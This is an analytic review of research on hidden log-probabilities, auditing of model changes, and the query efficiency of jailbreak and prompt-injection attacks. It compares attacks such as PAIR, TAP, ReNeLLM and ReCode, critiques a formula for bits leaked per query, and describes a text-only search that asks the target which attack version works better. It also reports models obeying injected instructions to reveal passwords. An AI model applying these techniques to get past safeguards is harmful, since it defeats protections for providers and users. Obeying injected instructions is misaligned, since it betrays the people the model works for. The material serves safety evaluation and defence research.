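| GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 | Only with reasoning off | Users' tests |
| Original GPT-5 | None | Error message reported by users |
| Gemini on Vertex AI | Up to 20 per token | Google's documentation, LangChain |
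| Claude | None | O'Reilly |
| Open-weight models on Fireworks | 5 per token | Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 test |

### What honest users and auditors lose

Developers use log-probabilities to judge how confident a model is. Suppose a company uses a model to sort customers' messages into complaints and questions. If the model gives "complaint" a probability of 51% and "question" 49%, the company can send that message to a person. If the company sees only the word "complaint", it can't tell whether the probability was 51% or 99%. It could ask the same question many times and count the answers, but even 100 calls would leave a typical error of about five percentage points when the two labels are equally likely. According to the O'Reilly article, even the top 20 log-probabilities can be too few for tasks with many categories.

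Providers have a commercial reason to withhold log-probabilities despite this drawback. Competitors can train a cheaper model to imitate an expensive one (distillation), and the cheaper model learns more from each example if it comes with log-probabilities. The article's author accepts that this is a real concern but still wants providers to return at least the top 20 log-probabilities, including for the model's reasoning.

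Withholding log-probabilities also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a provider has changed its model. Chauvin and colleagues designed a test that sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the test collects ten replies from each of two periods and averages each token's log-probability within each period. It then measures the typical difference between the two sets of averages. To see whether that difference could be due to chance, it repeatedly shuffles the 20 replies into random groups and counts how often the difference is at least as large.

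They tried the test on 290 altered versions of five open models and compared it with two tests that use only text. One uses 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and the other compares longer replies to 25 prompts. The accuracy figure is the chance that a changed model scores as more different than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

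| Test | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Longer text replies | 0.670 | $146 |

The multiple-choice test was almost as accurate overall, but it cost more than 2,000 times as much and missed small changes. When the researchers deleted some of a model's weights, the log-probability test reliably detected the change once about 0.1% were gone. The multiple-choice test needed about 6%, and the comparison of longer replies needed half. The log-probability test could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example. All three tests had trouble detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, because it changes the model much less. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

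The researchers then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details of the suspected changes, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. Without confirmation, some of the 37 may be false alarms. The test also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware.

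An auditor could use the method of Finlayson and colleagues to learn more about what kind of change a provider had made. If a model's logits change but still combine in the same $h$ independent ways, its last layer is probably the same, and the provider may have changed only a hidden prompt or some earlier layers. If the combinations change too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model or replaced it. The combinations also identify a model, so a company could check whether a rival was selling its model under another name. Finlayson and colleagues thought these uses outweighed the harm and saw no need for providers to close the leak. OpenAI's 2024 change made this kind of audit much more expensive but did not affect the one-token test, which needs only unbiased log-probabilities. Auditors can't use either method on GPT-6 Astra, which returns no log-probabilities, so they have to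 rely on the more expensive comparisons of text.

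## Jailbreak searches compared at equal numbers of queries, 2026

A language model's refusal gives an attacker one bit, as an image classifier's label does, but the refusal is harder to use. Image attacks rely on tiny pixel changes at the decision boundary, which have no equivalent in prompts, and the model may answer the same prompt differently the second time.

### How little a refusal tells the attacker

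Chatbots usually draw each token at random, so every prompt has a compliance rate, which is the share of attempts on which the model answers it. Suppose an attacker has two wordings of a request, and the model complies with one 1% of the time and with the other 2% of the time. The second wording is twice as good, but the model refuses both almost every time. To find out which is better from refusals alone, the attacker has to send each one many times and count. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculations, gives a formula for the number of samples of each:

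$$n = \frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $\bar p$ is their average. The two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.842 if the attacker accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| Compliance rates | Samples needed of each prompt |
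|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,510 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,318 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
| 20% and 40% | 82 |

When compliance rates are low, each tenfold drop in compliance means the comparison needs about ten times as many queries. A yes-or-no answer provides a full bit of information only when both outcomes are equally likely. At 1% compliance, it provides about 0.08 bits on average.

An attacker who sees only whether the model complied needs 4,636 queries to tell a 1% compliance rate from a 2% rate. By comparison, HopSkipJump needs about 26 queries to find the boundary between two ImageNet photos. If the model's first token determined whether it complied, and the service returned that token's log-probability, the attacker could tell the two rates apart with two queries.

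However, an attacker rarely needs to make this comparison. By the time they had sent both prompts 2,318 times, they would have received about 70 compliant answers. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

At a compliance rate of 1%, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts and a 90% chance within 230. Refusals are a poor guide to improving a prompt, but an attacker who can make enough queries can often succeed without better guidance. Knowing which wording works better matters more to attackers who plan to reuse a prompt for many requests, or whose prompts almost never work.

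To measure how much refusals vary, *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, with different random seeds and different amounts of randomness. A judge model sorted the replies into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one kind of reply. Some of this variation comes from the judge's errors, since a second judge agreed with it on only 89% of the replies that both labelled.

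The variation also differed by topic. On Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the requests about copyrighted material got notably inconsistent replies, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Requests that contained obviously harmful words tended to get steadier refusals. An attacker with a plainly harmful request will therefore often get the same refusal every time, and can't tell from it which wording is closer to working.

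### What the main kinds of search use

Most "black-box" jailbreak methods use more than whether the model refused. *SoK* (Xu, Hu et al., 2026) surveys 34 attacks. Of the nine that rely on gradients or scores, six need the model's weights and three use a surrogate. The other 25 need only the target's replies. Ten of these don't adapt to the replies, while 15 use them repeatedly to decide what to try next.

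The methods differ in which signal they use:

- **Fixed transformations.** The attacker rewrites the request according to a few rules chosen in advance and tries each version. The only thing they need to know is whether one worked.
- **Repeated sampling.** The attacker sends the same request, or randomly altered copies of it, until one works. The verdict on each attempt decides only when to stop.
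- **An attacking model.** A second language model writes the prompts. In some methods it reads the target's last reply and revises the prompt accordingly. In others, a judge model grades the replies and the search keeps the prompts with the best grades.

The first two kinds could run on refusal-only feedback, although the attacker would still have to read the few answers that were not refusals. The third kind usually needs the text of the replies, because the attacking model can use partial answers and explanations of refusals to revise its next prompt.

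A grade also has limits as a signal. In StrongREJECT, a scoring scheme that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, describe, a judge rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) a reply is, each from 1 to 5, and records whether it is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$). The score is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

The grade has nine possible scores, so it can carry up to 3.2 bits. But every refusal scores zero, so the grade can't distinguish between two refused prompts and helps only once the model has begun to answer. Partial answers are fairly common on some models. On Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that 10.9% of replies were partial answers and 5.9% were full ones.

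### Eleven attacks with the same query budget

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 11 attacks 100 queries to the target per harmful request. Refused, blocked and warm-up queries all counted towards this budget. A separate model, Llama Guard 4, judged success from the text of the reply, and an attack stopped at its first success.

The targets were Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss (20B and 120B), and GPT-4o. The requests came from two standard collections, 200 from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench. All methods with an attacking model used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The targets always chose the most likely token, so repeating a prompt exactly would usually have produced the same reply. Best-of-N, the repeated-sampling method, instead changed the prompt at random each time.

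The table shows the average success rate over the five targets on JailbreakBench as the query budget grows. Best-of-N is the only method in the table that doesn't use an attacking model.

| Attack | 1 query | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
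| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6.8% | 26.6% | 34.4% | 44.6% | 60.6% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |
| AutoDAN | 2.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 33.8% | 44.2% |
| GPTFuzzer | 5.6% | 17.4% | 23.6% | 30.2% | 39.8% |

ReNeLLM leads at every query budget, but the order of the other attacks changes with the budget. PAIR is last with one query, third with five and sixth with 100. TAP is ahead of Best-of-N at 10 queries, level with it at 30 and behind it at 100. A researcher could therefore make either TAP or Best-of-N look better by choosing the number of queries.

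The other three attacks were fixed transformations, which ran out of versions to try after five or eight queries. CodeAttack succeeded on 91% of the requests with at most eight queries, a higher rate than any method except ReNeLLM achieved with 100 queries. CipherChat reached 82% with five queries, and DeepInception reached 31% with eight.

PAIR and TAP, which revise their prompts in response to the target, did worse than CodeAttack, which doesn't adapt. ReNeLLM does much of its work before the target sees anything. An attacking model rewrites the request, and a filter on the attacker's side checks the result and may send it back for another rewrite. On Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM reached a 60% success rate with one query to the target and about 17 calls to the attacking model per request. PAIR needed up to 13 queries but only seven calls to its attacking model. As with surrogates for image classifiers,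 attackers can save queries by doing more work on their own hardware.

Results on the gpt-oss models offer some evidence of how much the wording of replies helps an attack. He et al. suggest that AutoDAN-Turbo, which chooses its next strategy based on the last reply, did badly on these models because their refusals are so uniform. On HarmBench, its success rate was about 90% on both Llama models but 39% and 16% on the two gpt-oss models. Best-of-N, which doesn't use the replies to choose prompts, fell less, from 96% and 93% to 92% and 71%. But GPTFuzzer also fell sharply, from about 80% to 27% and 16%, although it varies a pool of ready-made prompts without analysing how the target words its refusals. Uniform refusals may partly explain these drops, but the gpt-oss models may also resist some kinds of prompt better.

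When He and colleagues replaced the attacking model with Mistral-7B, the JailbreakBench averages moved by up to 11 points, but ReNeLLM and Best-of-N remained first and second. A few figures look wrong. In one case GPTFuzzer failed on 97% of requests, so it must have used at least 97 of its 100 queries on average, but the paper reports an average of 61.4. Rainbow Teaming scored 0% on HarmBench and 47% on JailbreakBench against the larger gpt-oss model, which suggests that the HarmBench run failed for a technical reason.

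### Newer models and a budget of 20

He and colleagues also tested three commercial models released between August 2025 and February 2026, with 20 queries per JailbreakBench request and a stricter judge. For this test they added their own attack, ReCode, built from the parts that had done well in the first comparison.

| Attack | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
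| CodeAttack (8 queries) | 76% | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| Best-of-N | 36% | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| TAP | 31% | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 83% | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| ReCode | 98% | 85% | 80% | 46% |

The success of simple methods on the older models mostly did not carry over to newer ones. TAP beat the three other existing attacks on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so an attack may benefit from using the model's replies when the model resists ready-made transformations. ReCode is evidence against a general rule, though, because it writes each attempt from scratch with one call to the attacking model and judges each reply only to decide whether to try again. It averaged about seven queries per request on GPT-5. A provider gains almost nothing by hiding log-probabilities from an attack like this, which doesn't use them.

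### What earlier success rates measured

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published success rates can't support the comparisons they are used for. In one of their examples, a new attack had a reported success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for an established method. The new attack was scored on the best of 392 replies to each request, while the established method was scored on a single reply. If each reply had a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 replies would include at least one harmful reply 98% of the time.

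The average success rate of a single reply doesn't determine how much repetition helps. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each request $i$ its own success probability, $\theta_i$. If attempts are independent, the expected share of $m$ requests that succeed within $N$ attempts is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-\theta_i)^N\right]$$

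Suppose one model complies with any given request 1% of the time, and another always complies with one request in 100 and never with the rest. Both have an average compliance rate of 1%. After 100 attempts per request, the attacker has succeeded on 63% of requests against the first model but only 1% against the second.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in Llama 2. When they made the model's word choice more random, about 20% of single replies still succeeded, except at the most extreme settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose, because more requests went from a success rate of about zero to slightly above zero.

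One proposed test for any new attack that gets many attempts is simply to compare it with sending the plain request the same number of times. Three groups, including Luo and Han (2026) in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, have tried this on Llama 2. Their results range from 9% to 100%, although none of them altered the requests.

| Researchers | Replies per request | What counted as success | Requests that succeeded |
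|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 100 | No listed refusal phrase | 100% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 100 | High grade from a judge model | 50% |
| Chouldechova and colleagues | 50 | A judge's verdict | 83% |
| Luo and Han | 80 | A judge model's verdict | 9% |

The 100% in the first row means that each of Nguyen and colleagues' 50 requests got at least one reply without a standard refusal phrase. Some of those replies were incoherent, and after reading them, Nguyen and colleagues put the true success rate at roughly 42%. An attacker with refusal-only feedback would have counted all 50 as successes. An attack that translates requests into less common languages had the same problem, succeeding 96% of the time by the refusal-phrase test but 2.7% by the graded one. On one of the three models, most of the replies they checked had just translated the request back into English.

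The other rows, like the results of He and colleagues, depend on a human or automated judge reading the text. The 83% probably overstates the danger. Chouldechova and colleagues made the replies unusually random and took their requests from an earlier study that included harmless questions, such as how to use adult dating apps. Luo and Han used a different set of requests and a different judge. Judges also make mistakes, and more attempts give them more chances to do so. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of harmless replies will report a success on about 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each, even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

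Luo and Han compared each group of attacks in their study with repeating the plain request, using 100 JailbreakBench requests and six models, from the older Vicuna to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. With 80 queries, the plain request succeeded 37% of the time on average, TAP 46% and ReNeLLM 76%, so most of TAP's success rate could have come from repetition. Three attacks that ask the model to play a fixed persona did worse than the plain request on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, succeeding at most 1% of the time. Some fixed transformations did far better than repetition. The best, SeqBreak, succeeded 93% of the time with 36 queries, compared with 34% for the plain request.

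### How layered defences change the results

Luo and Han then tested 15 defences, alone and combined, on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Some filter the user's prompt, some filter the model's reply, and others add text to the prompt to make the model more careful. Against these defences they ran five of the strongest attacks from the first part of the study, with the same query budgets.

The added text cut the success rate by at most 31% on average, compared with 80% for the best single filter on prompts and 71% for the best on replies. The table gives the three combinations that Luo and Han recommend for different purposes. To measure answer quality, another model scored the model's responses to ordinary instructions.

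| Defences | Average cut in success rate | Change in answer quality | Extra time per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompt filters | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |
| Two prompt filters, two reply filters | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.5 seconds |
| Two prompt filters, added text, three reply filters | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.2 seconds |

On two newer models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the same combinations cut the success rate by 85% to 100%. They also blocked 1% to 8% of harmless questions that resembled harmful ones.

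The largest cut would reduce an attack's success rate from 90% to about 2%, but only within the original query budget. If that budget was 36 queries and every request was equally likely to succeed, 360 queries would raise the rate to about 21%. The increase would be smaller if the remaining successes came from a few vulnerable requests. An attacker who sent hundreds of blocked prompts might also lose the account before finishing.

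A filter that replaces the model's reply with a standard message also limits what the attacker can learn. It hides the wording that PAIR and TAP use, leaving them one bit of information. If several filters return the same message, the attacker can't tell which one blocked the prompt. Luo and Han's results don't measure this effect, because four of their five attacks use prompts prepared in advance and the fifth, ReNeLLM, does much of its work before querying the target. The large cuts therefore come mainly from blocking harmful prompts and replies, and it is unknown how much more filters hinder an attack that depends on reading replies.

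They also chose the five attacks for their success against undefended models, so none was designed to get past these filters. They left out the strongest commercial models, partly because attacks on them almost never succeeded in pilot runs. But ReCode, an attack by He and colleagues, succeeded on GPT-5, which shows that a low success rate for existing attacks may not last once someone builds a new one.

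## An estimate of how many queries hidden logits cost, 2025

Luo and Han, like He and colleagues, gave attackers only the text of the model's replies, so their comparisons can't show how many queries logits would have saved. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin proposed a formula for the saving and ran an experiment to confirm it. The paper was a Spotlight at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, according to *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from their university, MBZUAI. The experiment suggests that logits reduce the number of queries about tenfold. But the formula is wrong as stated, and the experiment also has problems.

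### Bits leaked per query

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability $p$, the uncertainty is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

For a target $T$ that the attacker wants to know and a signal $Z$ that the attacker sees, the mutual information is

$$I(Z;T) = H(T)-H(T\mid Z)$$

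Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the target before the reply, and $H(T\mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after it. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a model has a hidden instruction, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and each reply points to the right answer 90% of the time. One reply reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47, so it carries 0.53 bits. A reply that is always right carries 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no target.

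Kaneko and Baldwin treat every attack as an attempt to learn a target of this kind, such as whether a jailbreak succeeds or what a hidden prompt contains. The signal is everything the service shows in reply to one query. If the attacker accepts a probability $\varepsilon$ of failure, their theorem gives the minimum number of queries as

$$N_{\min}(\varepsilon) \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I_{\max}}$$

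where $I_{\max}$ is the most that any single query can leak. For a 1% chance of failure, the numerator is 6.64. An attacker would need at least 665 queries if each leaked 0.01 bits, and 67 if each leaked 0.1. MBZUAI presents this as a budget: a provider that knows the leak per query and limits the number of queries can calculate the attacker's best possible progress.

### Seven models and four levels of disclosure

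The experiment used GPT-4o mini (which the paper labels GPT-4), DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of the open model OLMo 2, and two versions of Llama 4. It covered three kinds of attack:

- **Jailbreaks.** An attack succeeded if OpenAI's automated moderation service flagged the model's reply as harmful.
- **System-prompt leakage.** The attacker tried to recover the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. The recovered text had to score at least 0.80 on a standard measure of overlap with the original.
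- **Relearning.** The researchers made a model forget certain articles, and the attacker tried to get them back. The same overlap score decided success.

The attacker saw only the text of the reply, the text with logits, the text with the model's written reasoning, or all three. Kaneko and Baldwin used two adaptive searches, PAIR and GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). GCG adds a string of tokens to the request and improves that string one token at a time. For comparison, they paraphrased the request repeatedly without using the replies. Every attack stopped after 2,000 queries.

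Attackers needed about a thousand queries with text alone, about a hundred with logits, and a few dozen with the full reasoning. Logits did not help paraphrasing, which did not use them.

The researchers estimated the leak per query by training a small language model on the signals and the success labels. They plotted the number of queries against the leak on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 would mean that doubling the leak halves the number of queries. The average slope for each model was between −0.97 and −1.03 for the adaptive attacks, and between −0.32 and 0.26 for paraphrasing.

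### Where the proof fails

A yes-or-no target with even odds holds one bit. If every reply is correct, one query reveals the answer with certainty, but the formula's query count keeps growing as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The formula also requires a query when the attacker accepts a 50% chance of error, though a coin toss achieves that error rate without any queries.

The formula is still wrong when the replies are noisy. The table compares its estimate with the number of queries an attacker needs when each reply is right 90% of the time and the attacker takes the majority answer.

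| Accepted chance of error | Always right: formula | Always right: actual | Right 90% of the time: formula | Right 90% of the time: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 10% | 4 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 1% | 7 | 1 | 13 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1 | 19 | 9 |

The mistake is in how the proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that links the chance of a wrong guess to the uncertainty that remains. For a yes-or-no target, an attacker who guesses wrongly with probability at most $\varepsilon$ (below one half) can have at most $h(\varepsilon)$ bits of uncertainty left. With even odds, $N$ replies must therefore supply at least $1-h(\varepsilon)$ bits, so

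$$N \ge \frac{1-h(\varepsilon)}{I_{\max}}$$

This minimum never exceeds $1/I_{\max}$, however small $\varepsilon$ becomes. Kaneko and Baldwin start from the same inequality and correctly observe that $h(\varepsilon)$ is less than $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. They then conclude that the replies must supply at least $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, but this doesn't follow. Replacing $h(\varepsilon)$ with the larger quantity gives a minimum of only $1-\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. At a 1% chance of error, that is −5.6 bits, a minimum that any set of replies meets.

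Their version for targets with many possible values begins with a valid result. If there are $K$ equally likely values, the attacker needs at least

$$N \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K-1}{I(Z;T)}$$

The paper then replaces the numerator with $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, which is valid when $K is large enough but discards most of the bound. For a hidden prompt with $2^{100}$ equally likely versions, the original numerator is 98 at a 1% chance of error and 98.9 at 0.1%, while the simplified one is 6.6 and 10. The number of queries needed depends almost entirely on the length of the secret and very little on the accepted chance of error.

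The theorem is also about guessing whether a jailbreak succeeds, which doesn't help an attacker who needs to make one succeed. If a model refuses everything, an attacker may know this for certain and still never get an answer.

A logarithm does appear when an attacker keeps trying, but it doesn't come from information in the replies. If independent attempts each succeed 1% of the time, the attacker needs 459 of them to reduce the chance of failure to 1%, and 688 to reduce it to 0.1%. This small increase also contradicts the paper's claim that an attacker who learns almost nothing from the replies needs roughly $1/\varepsilon$ queries, since $1/\varepsilon$ would grow tenfold between these two cases.

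### What the sequential test supports

Kaneko and Baldwin also argue that an attacker can match their minimum with a sequential probability ratio test, a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Let $p_1(z)$ and $p_0(z)$ be the probabilities of a reply $z$ when the true answer is "yes" and "no". After each reply, the attacker adds

$$\ell(z)=\log_2\frac{p_1(z)}{p_0(z)}$$

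to a running total, and stops when the total passes $\log_2\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ in either direction. When replies are right 90% of the time, this amounts to waiting until one answer is far enough ahead of the other. Stopping at a lead of two takes 2.4 queries on average and gives the wrong answer 1.2% of the time. A lead of three takes 3.7 queries and reduces the errors to 0.14%.

When the answer is "yes", each reply changes the total by an average of $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, so the test takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/D$ queries. The paper replaces $D$ with mutual information on the grounds that the two differ by a factor of at most two. It gets that factor by equating mutual information with the average of the divergences in the two directions, but mutual information is smaller than that average. In the example, $D$ is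 2.54 bits and the mutual information is 0.53 bits, a ratio of about 4.8. The ratio falls towards four as the replies become noisier, and $D$ is infinite when they are always right.

With even odds, mutual information is at most half of $D$. The formula therefore safely estimates how many queries are enough, up to a constant, if the attacker knows both sets of probabilities and no single reply changes the total too much. The paper presents the same expression as the minimum number of queries any attacker needs.

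A correct minimum needs both quantities. Naghshvar and Javidi (2013), in *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, study someone who chooses which question to ask next and pays for each answer and for a wrong conclusion. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, their result implies that the average number of questions is at least about

$$\frac{H(T)}{I_{\max}}+\frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{D_{\max}}$$

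Mutual information limits how fast the questioner can narrow down the possibilities, and divergence limits how fast they can become sure of the answer. The proof assumes that no single reply can settle the question. Without that assumption, $D_{\max}$ could be infinite, and extra certainty would require no extra queries.

The number of queries still grows logarithmically when replies are noisy. In the table, each tenfold cut in the accepted error below 10% requires four more queries. *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2012), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, proves that growth is also logarithmic when the questioner fixes the number of questions in advance, although the formula then has a different divergence in its denominator.

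*Spore* (2026), a paper by other researchers on extracting private data from language models, has already adopted the flawed version of the formula as a lower limit. It also notes that a reply can carry at most one bit about a yes-or-no target, but doesn't mention that one such bit can be enough.

### Problems with the measurements

The experiment could still be a good guide to the value of logits, since the query counts don't depend on the theorem. The leak estimates are harder to trust. For jailbreaks, the moderation service determines the success label from the text of the reply, so logits can't add information about the label for anyone who already has that text. If the estimated leak rose when the researchers added logits, the extra input may have made the label easier for their small model to predict.

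According to the paper's conclusion, revealing logits or reasoning adds about half a bit per query. A yes-or-no label can carry half a bit only if the rarer outcome happens at least 11% of the time. If 11% of replies were successful jailbreaks, an attacker who ignored all feedback would succeed after about nine queries on average. Either the data behind the estimate contained far more successes than the searches did, or the estimate is too high. MBZUAI acknowledges that the leak figures are approximate.

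The statistics for the slopes have problems too. Kaneko and Baldwin say that no model's slope differs significantly from −1, with every p-value above 0.05, but their table gives 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. One low value among many tests could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence against a slope of −1. The high values are stranger. The table is supposed to show each model's lowest p-value across three tasks, and for the smallest OLMo model it is 0.978. If the slope were −1 and the tests were sound and independent, the chance that all three p-values would be that high is about one in 100,000. The caption may describe the figures wrongly, or the tests may have overestimated the noise.

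The moderation service also affects the query counts. It flags harmful content whether or not that content usefully answers the request, and like any automated judge, it makes mistakes that add up over a long search. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000, it would produce a false success on 86% of requests within 2,000 queries.

The paper reports different savings in different places. The abstract gives about a thousand queries for text alone, but according to the conclusion, logits or reasoning cut the median for jailbreaks "from thousands of queries to tens". The experiment capped attacks at 2,000 queries, so it could not have measured a median of several thousand. The results section reports a smaller saving, roughly tenfold, for logits and reasoning together. The cap may also hide part of the saving from logits. If many text-only attacks reached 2,000 queries without succeeding,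 counting them as 2,000 or leaving them out would understate how many queries text-only attacks need.

### How the attacks used logits

GCG normally uses the model's gradient to choose which tokens to try, so nobody outside OpenAI can run the ordinary version on GPT-4o mini. The paper's appendix describes a gradient-free substitute that tries every candidate token at each position and keeps the one that most shifts the reply from words of refusal towards words of acceptance.

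With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, trying every token at one position would take 100,000 queries, 50 times the cap. The researchers must have used a much shorter list of candidates or counted queries differently. OpenAI's interface returns log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens, so the attacker may not see one for every word that signals acceptance or refusal.

When the attacker had no logits, the researchers estimated the missing likelihoods by sampling replies. The number of extra queries needed without logits therefore depends partly on how many samples they took for each estimate. If they took ten, the text-only attack would need ten times as many queries by design. Ilyas and colleagues' label-only image attack had the same weakness.

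PAIR used logits much more crudely. Along with the target's reply, the attacking model received the average logit over a sentence. That number reflects how strongly the target favoured the words it wrote, so a confident refusal could score as high as a confident answer. The results combine PAIR and GCG as adaptive attacks, so they don't show which of them produced the saving.

Some of the saving attributed to visible reasoning may come from a change in the models' behaviour rather than from what the attacker saw. GPT-4o mini and the OLMo models wrote out their reasoning only because the researchers asked them to, and asking a model to reason can change its answer.

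The tenfold figure is therefore best read as a rough estimate for particular versions of two 2023 attacks, with a moderation service used to judge jailbreaks. It suggests that logits can help an attacker whose method was built to use them, but it doesn't show that every attacker would need ten times as many queries without them. A direct comparison on the same models found that attackers lost little when they had only text.

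## Text replies against log-probabilities on the same models, 2025

Kaneko and Baldwin's text-only attackers learned from the model's replies to their attack prompts. In *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues instead showed the target model two versions of an attack and asked it which was closer to working. They compared this text-only method with attacks that read log-probabilities, on the same models.

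The attacker makes a small random change to a prompt or image and asks the model to compare the old and new versions. If the model picks the new version, the attacker keeps the change. Otherwise, the attacker discards it and tries another. An attacker with log-probabilities also makes random changes, but keeps those that improve the score.

Asking the model to compare two prompts can be informative even when it would refuse both. When both prompts rarely work, finding the better one by counting refusals takes thousands of queries. Suppose the model can pick the better prompt 70% of the time and its errors are independent. The attacker could then ask 15 times and take the majority answer, which would be right 95% of the time. In practice the errors may not be independent, since a model that misjudges a pair once may misjudge it every time.

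### Comparisons and stated confidence

Models asked for a confidence score use only a few different numbers. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that can read images, how confident it was that a photo showed a particular object, it nearly always answered 0, 5 or 95. An attacker making small changes would usually get the same number before and after.

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found the same pattern in newer models. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered test questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings covered 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a rating of 100, but only 79% of those were right.

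A model's confidence rating loses much of its detail when the model writes it as text. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that written ratings took at most 12 distinct values on any dataset, while ratings calculated from the log-probabilities of the digits took between 630 and 2,227. Log-probabilities would therefore help an attacker even if the attack relied on the model's stated confidence.

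Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, tested comparisons as a substitute for ratings, though not for attacks. They asked five models which of two questions they were more confident of having answered correctly. They then combined many of these choices into a score for each question, using methods designed to rank players in games. One of them, the Bradley-Terry model, chooses the scores $s_i$ so that they best fit

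$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

The researchers measured a model's accuracy when it could skip the questions it was least sure of. Comparisons consistently beat stated confidence, though only by 3.5% on average. An attacker doesn't need to calculate scores like these, because each step only requires choosing between two versions.

### A check against real logits

Zhang, Ding and colleagues tested the comparisons on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, whose logits anyone can read. They used the Square Attack, a score-based image attack that changes one randomly placed square at a time and keeps each change that improves the score. For each change, they checked whether the model's choice between the two images agreed with the difference in its logits.

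On average, the model chose the more effective image. It sometimes chose the less effective one, but only when the two logits were close. Its more common error was rejecting a change that would have helped, which slows the search but does not misdirect it. If the model accepted only one in four helpful changes, the search would need about four times as many queries to make the same progress.

Closed models also accepted changes more readily in the study. When a company withholds a model's scores, outsiders cannot check how many of those changes actually helped. The check on Qwen covers only images, but the text-only method did best on prompts.

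### Prompt injection

The researchers built 56 test cases for prompt injection. In each, the model had an ordinary job, such as summarising a document, and the material it was given included an instruction to do something harmful, such as revealing a password. The attacker added a short string of tokens to this instruction, and the search changed that string. The attack succeeded if the model carried out the instruction.

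| Model | Before the search | With log-probabilities | With text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.1% | 61.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 76.8% | 75.0% |
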